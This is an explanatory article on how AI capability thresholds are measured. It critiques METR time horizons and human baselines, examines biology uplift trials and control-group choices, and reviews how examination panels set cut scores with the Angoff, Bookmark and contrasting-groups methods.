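As a result, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a developer had set thresholds at 3 and 30 minutes, models would have crossed the second soon after the first, with little real difference in capability. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be more flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those they studied, which went up to about 30 hours.

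They object to interpreting each point on METR's graph as a number of hours, but they do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated the models' abilities without converting them to human time, and rescaled the results, their graph looked almost identical to METR's.

The relationship between human time and difficulty may also be weaker outside software. METR found little correlation between the two when it tested models on video understanding. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of a well-known series of mathematical programming problems, found the method useful for ranking models. But the horizons depended on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task, so the study treats them as summaries of one benchmark.

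Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own research work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations predict METR's results from another index of AI capabilities, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. METR's original tasks are also tidier than most real work, which would make its horizons longer than the companies' figures.

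Kwa and colleagues at METR concede that last point. They checked their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points.

They argue that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, and an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the rate of growth unchanged. If all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given level a little over three doublings later than the graph shows. That delay is about two years at the original rate, or one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

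ErnestScribbler's independent reanalysis supports this defence, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the graph shows.

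Naam responds to the defence by arguing that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a constant error can't explain the disagreement, because the trends differ too. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but METR's evidence on messiness is also inconclusive, because none of its tasks was as messy as real research.

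Even if METR is right about the trend, the trend is more useful for forecasting than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which depends on how capable the model is now. If a model's estimated horizon is 40 hours but the true value could be as low as 17 or as high as 92, people could reasonably disagree about whether it has crossed any threshold in that range.

### What developers report about their baselines

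METR is unusual in publishing enough about its baselines for outsiders to find their weaknesses. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. They assessed each study against a checklist, based on measurement research, for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. Claims that a model is "superhuman" often rest on such comparisons.

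STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests, would give readers some of the missing information. Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline should report who the participants were, how it recruited them, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. It should also describe how it elicited their performance, which could include the time limit and the pay. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another comparison. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet all these requirements with a poor baseline, but readers would be able to see the problem.

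Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM standard. The reports predated STREAM and were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its ability was worrying.

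Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison was uneven, as they acknowledge, because the experts had to find every correct answer on the virology test, while Gemini had to choose only one. Switching from the experts' format to Gemini's raised o3's score by 15 percentage points.

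Across the three reports, at least one developer partly or fully met 16 of STREAM's 23 applicable criteria. None of the reports included an example question or fully described how the developer had prompted its model. No developer stated a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion about the model.

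## How does the choice of control group change the result of an uplift trial?

Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people, while experts' scores and task times only show how it compares with them. Evaluators choose who is in the trial's control group and what tools the group can use, and those choices can change the result even when the model stays the same.

### How a trial works

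*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people recruited around Boston, who had almost no laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. If participants had picked their own group, the most skilled or motivated might have chosen the AI, and their ability would have looked like help from the model.

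Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results.

The researchers also kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, since this could have affected their marking. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone tested them. The team had registered its main outcome before the trial started, so it could not later pick the most striking of many results.

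Even a careful trial can have a control group that is slightly too strong or too weak. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, which could have made the models look less helpful than they were, although leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. On the other hand, the control group could not email anyone or post a question on a forum. A real novice might have a friend who knows biology, and would then do better than this control group.

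Anthropic says it compares its models with the internet in its own trials because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. In one trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gives the group size as 8 to 10 people and lists no trials at the other six companies it covered. The internet is a sensible comparison for someone who would otherwise have no AI, but not for someone who already uses a chatbot.

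### Differences and ratios

Evaluators can express uplift as a difference (the AI group's success rate minus the control group's) or as a ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's).

Suppose 20 in 100 people finish a task with a model and 10 in 100 finish without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or twofold. If the evaluators also stop the control group from watching instructional videos, and only 2 in 100 finish, the uplift rises to 18 points, or tenfold, even though the group with the model did no better than before.

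Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure:

*U* = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

Vaccaro and colleagues like *U* because it is easy to understand and has no units, so evaluators can compare uplift across tasks scored in different ways. If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone with the model does, *U* is infinite. They treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny.

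But a control group can also score zero by chance. About 6.6% of the control group in Hong's trial completed the main sequence of tasks. If that is the true rate, a control group of six people would have a 66% chance of containing no successes. For a group of 76, the chance is about 0.6%. A single success in the treatment group of a small trial could therefore produce an infinite uplift ratio, when a larger trial would have produced a modest one.

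### The Mythos Preview trial

In April 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The card describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

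Twelve people used Mythos Preview and averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 6.6. Six people had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than this group. The internet-only average in the table, 11.6, is an assumed figure, included to show how much the choice of comparison can matter. The last column shows the same results as failures avoided.

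| Mythos Preview compared with | Average failures in the comparison group | Reduction in failures | Increase in failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 11.6 (assumed) | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

The uplift ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.7-fold, though the Mythos Preview group's work is the same in every row. The ratio also changes considerably depending on whether evaluators count failures or successes. Two trials might count different things, which weakens the argument that evaluators can compare ratios across tasks.

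Opus 4.5 is the older of the two earlier models, yet its users had fewer critical failures than users of Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a separate trial with its own control group of 11. Participants in that trial had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Anthropic warns that different conditions may explain some of the differences between groups. If an extra day or unusually good recruits can affect the result more than a newer model does, the 1.5-fold improvement over Opus 4.6 is also uncertain.

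Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random, or whether the groups worked at the same time. The groups were also small. If one of the six people in the internet-only group had had six more failures, the group's average would have risen by one, compared with less than 0.1 in a group of 76.

Anthropic wants to measure uplift over the tools of 2023, including that year's AI models, and neither comparison quite does that. People with those tools would presumably have done better than the internet-only group and worse than the group with Opus 4.6. The uplift over them would then be more than 1.5-fold but less than the uplift over the internet-only group.

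No participant produced a protocol without critical failures. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two. A large relative improvement can still leave people far from success. Suppose all 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. Someone who averages 4.3 failures would avoid all 18 about 0.7% of the time, and someone who averages 6.6 would do so about 0.03% of the time. The chance of a flawless protocol would be 27 times as high with Mythos Preview, but still below 1%, and someone would then have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

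In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts graded the plans and found none that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic mentions no control group, and without one, graders have to guess how good each plan would have been if its author had worked without the model.

### Novices in a real laboratory

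When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. It had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one by Hong and colleagues, which had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to.

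The main outcome of that trial was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, or 0.79 times the control group's rate.

This result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

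The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion study predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still much too high.

The low success rates reduced the trial's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the share of novices who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%.

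How reassuring the result is depends on how large an effect a developer is worried about. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. Five times the control group's rate would be 33%. The trial would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, and its interval excludes it. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to complete these tasks, but poor evidence against a doubling.

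Other results suggest that AI did help a little:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.
- When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
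- Combining the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it still includes no effect and even some harm.

The researchers did this combined analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But a trial can only detect uplift if the task is neither too hard nor too easy for the control group. The core sequence was too hard, while smaller steps were easy enough for the researchers to measure performance.

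### Who uses the model

The same models outperformed experts on written biology tests, even though the laboratory result was weak. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People in the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

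Novices may also not have used the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. More practice might not have helped, because people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

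Experts are better than novices at judging a model's advice, but they also do better without it, so a trial with expert participants leaves less room for improvement. Some of the experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview thought it was most useful in the areas they knew least about. According to Anthropic, one of them cautioned that people are also worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field, so the model may only have seemed more useful there.

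Uplift results from one group are hard to apply to another. Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons covers people with a basic technical background, but the biologists in its protocol trial had PhD-level training. Undergraduates might gain more from the model because they start with less knowledge, or gain less because they can't recognize its errors.

### Results that arrive late

Hong's trial finished on August 22, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so participants could use it for only about the last two weeks. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, and six days later Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. Anthropic says the wet-lab evidence remained ambiguous partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

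Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to keep up. Evaluators would use past trials to work out how uplift varies with scores on ordinary benchmarks, then predict the uplift from a new model:

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ

Each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is how much predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Developers would run a new human trial only as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high.

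This would be much faster, but evaluators would need many comparable trials to estimate the numbers in the formula. Few trials exist, and they use different tasks and control groups. Benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum would also be of little use, because a new model can't score much higher even if it gives people much more help.

### When people won't work without AI

A control group without AI becomes harder to recruit as people come to depend on AI. METR ran into this problem with software developers. Using data from February to June 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It started a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that the new data are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have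 to work without AI.

The developers who refuse to take part are likely to be those who gain most from AI. Random assignment can't correct for this because they are missing from both groups, so METR thinks its estimate of the benefit is probably too low. METR (2026) adds that the problem will get worse as AI improves. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

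Even the first result may be of little use for predicting what another trial would find. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI's effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat could give anything from −55% to +193%, which includes both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

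In November 2026, METR tried a design in which everyone had AI. The pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster.

People with Fable 5 did as well after about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in the full eight. That is a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4) in the human time needed to reach the same result, not in how fast the final program ran.

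Nobody had to work without AI, so this design should put off fewer people. But it measures only the improvement from one model to another. If Opus 4.6 already made researchers three times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 5.4 times as fast (3 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 gave them no help, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's High threshold for AI research is defined relative to researchers in 2024, so an evaluator would need to know how much Opus 4.6 had improved on the tools of that year.

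The design is also open to the ratcheting effect that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. If four successive models each made researchers 1.8 times faster than the one before, the speed-up measured in every trial would be the same, even though researchers would have become more than ten times as fast overall (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5).

A cheaper alternative is to replace the control group with an estimate. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes estimating how long a task would take someone without AI, then timing a person doing it with the latest model. Testing 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 per model.

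One of its examples is a simple interpreter for the JavaScript programming language, which it estimates would have taken 80 hours in 2022. If a programmer with AI finishes in two hours, the uplift is 40-fold. But if the true figure for 2022 was 40 hours, the uplift is only 20-fold, and there is no control group to reveal the mistake. Using the same estimate for every model would at least keep the comparison between models fair.

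Both of these designs use fixed tasks, whereas in ordinary work AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make charts in one hour, and making them by hand would have taken 40. That is a 40-fold speed-up on a new task, but it adds little to the value of the researcher's work if the charts are barely useful. For a threshold about the pace of AI research, the value of the work matters more than the speed-up on any single task.

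### Should uplift be the main safety measure?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that harmful uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. Benchmarks and expert ratings assess what a model produces, and red-teaming usually stops once the model produces something harmful. None of these methods shows whether a person could use the output to cause harm, or whether they could have done just as well with a search engine.

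They also point out that the wording of AI companies' thresholds already commits the companies to tracking uplift. But the companies use different tasks and scoring methods, and Vaccaro and colleagues criticize existing studies for small samples and missing control groups.

The main objection to relative uplift is that it doesn't show whether the final plan would work. If one model raises someone's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to five in a million, the uplift is fivefold, but the person will still almost certainly fail. If another raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the uplift is only 1.5-fold, but the person is now more likely than not to succeed. A developer that ranked the models by relative uplift would wrongly treat the first as more dangerous.

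Absolute success rates also have a weakness, because some people would succeed without the model. Anthropic found that experts could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios. If such an expert writes a workable plan with a model's help, the plan's quality alone is weak evidence of what the model contributed. Evaluators need to report the success rates of both the assisted group and the control group so that readers can calculate the difference and the ratio.

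Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing how the model does the task alone. Anthropic came close to this in its protocol trial by running Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with extra tools and no human participant. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do by itself, although the extra tools make the comparison uneven. A trial with only the usual two groups would have shown that the biologists did better with the model, but not how well the model did without them.

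## How do examination panels set a cut score?

Uplift trials and benchmarks produce scores, but they don't show what score is too high. Examination boards similarly have to decide what score is good enough for someone to practise medicine or graduate from school. They use *standard setting*, a formal procedure in which a panel turns a description of adequate performance into a cut score.

*Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) uses the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is the lowest level of performance that is adequate for some purpose, and the passing score is the point on a particular test that represents that level. A developer's capability threshold is much like a performance standard, and its cut score is much like a passing score.

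Most of the field has given up the idea, common among early researchers, that every test has a correct passing score that a good enough panel would find. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that even perfectly chosen judges with a perfect method would have no "true" cut score to find. Reviewers can therefore check whether suitable people chose a cut score in a sensible way, but not whether the score is correct. Cizek compares this focus on procedure to due process in law, and it helps explain why setting a cut score takes so many steps.

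### Purpose and performance level description

A cut-score study starts with the decision that the score will inform. Zieky and Perie tell policymakers to ask how people make that decision now and why a cut score would improve it. Sometimes a cut score wouldn't help. For example, if passing unprepared candidates did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everyone.

Policymakers then name the levels they want to report, such as pass and fail, or basic, proficient and advanced. For each level, people who know the subject write a *performance level description*, which sets out what someone at that level knows and can do. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) reproduces the descriptions for fourth-grade reading in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks how well American pupils are doing. A pupil at the Basic level makes "relatively obvious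 connections" between a text and their own experience. A Proficient pupil can also draw conclusions from the text and recognise relationships such as cause and effect.

Deciding how much detail to include in the description of a passing candidate is hard. A vague description gives the panel little guidance. If the description lists many skills, some people who pass will lack some of them, because candidates pass on their total score and can make up for a weakness in one skill with strength in another.

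A panel should have a description of the performance level before it sets the cut score, because its task is to translate that description into a score. South Carolina followed this order when it set a cut score to identify third-graders who "substantially fail to demonstrate third-grade reading proficiency" (South Carolina Department of Education, 2017). Teachers helped write a fuller description of that level, and a panel then recommended the cut score over three rounds of ratings.

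### Choosing and training the panel

Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 panellists. Panellists should know the subject and what real candidates are like. A professor who hasn't taught beginners for 20 years may know the subject but not the candidates. For a school graduation test, the panel might also include employers and university staff.

Cizek and colleagues point out that the most expert panellists may not be typical of their profession. Leading surgeons, if a licensing board recruits only them, may demand more than a newly qualified doctor needs. Organisers therefore look for a mix of regions, workplaces and backgrounds as well as expertise.

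Setting cut scores this way takes a lot of time. Zieky and Perie calculate the time needed for reading and mathematics tests in six school grades, with a separate panel for each test. Twelve panels of 13 people, each meeting for two days, would take 312 days of panellists' time, plus 96 days of staff time.

Training focuses on the *borderline candidate*, a real or imagined test-taker who only just meets the standard. Panellists can easily end up picturing a typical successful candidate instead, which makes the cut score too high. If typical successful candidates get 85% of the questions right and borderline ones get 60%, a panel that pictures the typical candidate will fail many people who meet the standard.

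The trainers usually have panellists discuss the description until they agree on what the borderline candidate is like, then rate some practice questions. Panellists often take the test themselves. Zieky and Perie favour this because questions look easier to someone who has the answer key, and they suggest handing out the answers only after the panellists have tried the test.

### First ratings: the Angoff method

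The panel then rates the questions. William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971, almost in passing. He suggested that each judge go through the test and decide whether a "minimally acceptable person" could answer each question. In a footnote, he mentioned a slight variation in which judges estimate the *probability* that such a person would answer correctly, and this variation became the standard version. Angoff credited the method to Ledyard Tucker.

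If the borderline candidate has a 60% chance of answering a one-mark question correctly, that question adds 0.6 marks to the candidate's expected score. Adding up the probabilities for all the questions gives the expected score on the whole test. The panel's cut score is usually the average of the panellists' totals:

cut score = (sum of every panellist's ratings on every question) ÷ (number of panellists)

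Suppose five panellists rate six multiple-choice questions from an invented nursing examination. Each question is worth one mark and has four options.

| Question | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C | Panellist D | Panellist E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
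| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| **Total** | **3.90** | **3.30** | **4.50** | **3.50** | **3.75** | **3.79** |

The five totals add up to 18.95, so the panel's cut score is 18.95 ÷ 5 = 3.79 out of 6, or about 63%. Panellist B's rating of 0.25 on question 6 means B expects the borderline candidate only to guess. Ratings on a question with four options should not normally be lower than this.

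Candidates can only score whole marks, so a cut score of 3.79 has to be rounded. Cizek advises rounding up to 4, because a candidate with 3 marks has not reached the standard. Rounding up raises the requirement from 63% to 67% on such a short test, but on a 100-question test with the same average rating, the increase would only be from 63.2 marks to 64.

Panellist C, who has the highest expectations, strongly influences the average. The organisers could instead use the median, 3.75, or drop the highest and lowest totals and average the rest, which gives 3.72. The pass mark here is 4 under all three methods, but the organisers should still choose one before they see the ratings, so that nobody can accuse them of picking the answer they liked.

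Even if the panel is exactly right about the borderline candidate, someone who only just meets the standard will still fail about 39% of the time. With these average ratings, and assuming that the answers are independent, their chance of getting 4 or more is about 61%.

### Feedback and later rounds

After the first round, the organisers show panellists how their ratings compare with everyone else's. Those with the highest and lowest ratings on a question explain their reasons, and everyone may then change their ratings. Zieky and Perie advise against pressing panellists to agree.

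The organisers may also show how real candidates did. Suppose only 35% of all candidates answered question 6 correctly. Panellist C had expected 60% of *borderline* candidates to do so, which is hard to believe because borderline candidates are usually weaker than average. If C lowers that rating to 0.35 and the rating for question 5 to 0.55, C's total falls from 4.50 to 4.15 and the panel's cut score from 3.79 to 3.72.

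The discussion often brings panellists' standards closer together without changing the cut score much. Cizek gives ratings of ten questions by 13 panellists over two rounds. The panellists' individual standards ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. This narrowing could mean that panellists corrected their mistakes, or just that people with unusual views gave in.

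Later in the process, panellists may see what proportion of candidates would pass under their cut score. Some specialists object to showing data on real candidates, because the ratings are supposed to depend on what people should be able to do rather than what other people have done. Zieky and Perie reply that judges always have some idea of what people can do, so it might as well be accurate. For example, no panel would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because panellists already know that pupils can't.

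A more basic objection is that panellists can't do what the method requires. In 1993, a National Academy of Education report on NAEP called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that NAEP stop using it. The report questioned whether anyone could hold a borderline pupil in mind while working through a test one question at a time. Robert Glaser, who had introduced the idea of criterion-referenced measurement 30 years earlier, co-wrote the report. Cizek noted in 1996 that few researchers had yet tested these criticisms, and he expected the method to remain popular.

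### Adoption by a policy body

The panel only recommends a cut score. An education board, medical board or licensing agency then accepts, changes or rejects it. *A System of Performance Standards* (2016) calls this stage a policy review and suggests building it into the design of the test. The reviewers look at whether the cut scores are coherent, consistent and workable, and what consequences they would have.

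One reason to change a panel's recommended cut score is that it is inconsistent with another panel's. Suppose a mathematics test uses one scale for every grade, and one panel sets the proficient score at 615 for fifth-graders while another sets it at 575 for sixth-graders. A pupil who scored 600 in both years would become proficient without improving. In a study described by the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction, panellists spent three rounds on content alone and then met again to adjust the cut scores across grades.

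The board may also change the cut score because it thinks one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, it can lower the score by a few marks if it would rather pass a weak candidate than fail a good one. Subject expertise doesn't settle that choice, because it is about values. Zieky and Perie advise the organisers to record every adjustment and its reason, as though someone will have to defend the study long after the participants have forgotten the details.

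Cut scores can last a long time once a board adopts them. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) reports that NAEP's first attempt to set them, for mathematics in 1990, drew such serious criticism that the governing board had the work redone. Most of the cut scores from 1992 were still in use 25 years later.

### Simpler and older ways to rate questions

Many panellists find it difficult to estimate probabilities. Zieky and Perie suggest asking them to imagine 100 borderline candidates and say how many would answer correctly. Panels can also use Angoff's original suggestion, now known as the Yes/No method, in which panellists decide only whether the borderline candidate would get each question right.

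However, the Yes/No method discards information about how likely the borderline candidate is to get a question right. If that candidate has a 70% chance on each of ten questions, a panellist should answer "yes" ten times, which gives a cut score of 10, whereas the probability version gives 7. On a test with a wide range of difficulty, the errors on easy and hard questions may roughly cancel out. Cizek and colleagues describe a trial by Impara and Plake in which the two versions produced similar cut scores and the Yes/No ratings varied less. In another trial, the Yes/No ratings varied more.

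Leo Nedelsky's method, from 1954, works only for multiple-choice tests. Panellists cross out the options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. If two of four options remain, the question counts as 0.5, on the assumption that the candidate guesses between them. No question can count as a value between 0.5 and 1, because two remaining options give 0.5 and one gives 1. Panellists are reluctant to say that a borderline candidate would certainly get a question right, which may be why Nedelsky's method often produces low cut scores.

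In Robert Ebel's method, panellists sort the questions by difficulty and by importance, then estimate what percentage of each group a borderline candidate would answer correctly. This lets them expect more on essential material. They can also classify a question's relevance as "questionable".

### The Bookmark method

In the Bookmark method, panellists mark a point in a booklet of questions instead of estimating a probability for every question. The organisers use past results to order the questions from easiest to hardest, and print one per page. Each panellist reads through the booklet and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate would stop being likely to answer correctly. "Likely" usually means a chance of at least 67%, a figure called the *response probability*.

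Statisticians then work out how able a candidate must be to have that chance of answering the question at the bookmark. In the simplest model, the Rasch model, ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Setting the chance equal to the response probability, *R*, and solving for ability gives:

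ability at the cut = difficulty + ln(*R* ÷ (1 − *R*))

With a response probability of 50%, the last term is zero, so the required ability equals the question's difficulty. The term is 0.708 at 67% and 1.386 at 80%.

The choice of response probability can have a large effect on the cut score. Suppose a test has 50 questions, ten at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A panellist decides that the last question the borderline candidate is likely to get right has a difficulty of 0. The table shows how the cut score for this invented test changes with the response probability if the bookmark stays where it is.

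| Response probability | Ability at the cut | Expected marks out of 50 | Cut score, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 67% | 0.708 | 31.0 | 31 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 36.3 | 37 |

The pass mark rises by 12 marks because of a technical setting that few candidates will ever hear about.

In theory, panellists should cancel out this effect by moving their bookmarks. A borderline candidate with an ability of 0.708 has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 0.708. If the organisers ask about a 50% chance instead of 67%, the panellist should place the bookmark further into the booklet, and the cut score would be the same. This only works if panellists can tell a 50% chance from a 67% chance when they read a question. Cizek and colleagues left open whether panellists handle some response probabilities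 better than others.

The cut score can be higher than the number of pages before the bookmark, because a pupil who is likely to answer only the first few questions correctly will also pick up some marks on the later ones. In a British study of a 50-mark reading test for 11-year-olds, none of the 12 panellists who set the lowest standard placed a bookmark beyond page 6, but the cut score was about 15 marks.

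In the same study, three panellists chose page 5 and seven chose page 6. Page 6 should have been the stricter choice, but it led to a slightly lower required ability (−1.517, against −1.492). This happened because the organisers ordered the booklet by the ability needed for a 50% chance of a correct answer, but calculated the cut score from the ability needed for a 67% chance. The study used a more complicated model, in which some questions separate strong from weak pupils more sharply than others do, so the order of the questions can change with the probability. The difference was tiny here, but a panellist who moves a bookmark back to be lenient could raise the standard.

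### Judging candidates instead of questions

Teachers and examiners have far more practice judging whether people are competent than estimating probabilities for imaginary candidates, and some methods use that experience. Judges classify real candidates, or samples of their work, as competent or not without knowing their scores. The organisers then find the score that best matches those judgments.

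In the *contrasting groups* method, judges classify candidates as qualified or unqualified. The organisers work out what share of the candidates at each score are qualified, and one obvious cut score is the point where that share reaches 50%. In real data the share fluctuates from one score to the next, so the organisers smooth it first. If judges consider 40% of candidates qualified at a score of 59, 65% at 60 and 45% at 61, the average of the three shares is 50%, which is a more believable estimate than 65% for candidates who scored 60.

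A cut at 50% makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Let *q* be the share of candidates at some score who are qualified. If the board passes everyone with that score, the expected harm per person is (1 − *q*) times the harm of passing an unqualified candidate. If it fails them all, the expected harm is *q* times the harm of failing a qualified one. These are equal when:

*q* = harm of passing an unqualified candidate ÷ (harm of passing an unqualified candidate + harm of failing a qualified one)

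If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score should be set where 67% of candidates are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the cut score should be set where 75% are. For airline pilots the ratio would presumably be much higher. Suppose 50% of candidates are qualified at a score of 60, 67% at 66 and 75% at 70. A board that first considers the two mistakes equally bad, then decides that passing an unqualified candidate is three times as bad, should raise the cut score from 60 to 70 even without new evidence about the candidates. Zieky and Perie consider this the method with the strongest theoretical basis because it lets a board estimate how often it will make each kind of mistake. But it requires many judgments, ideally of at least 100 candidates at each level.

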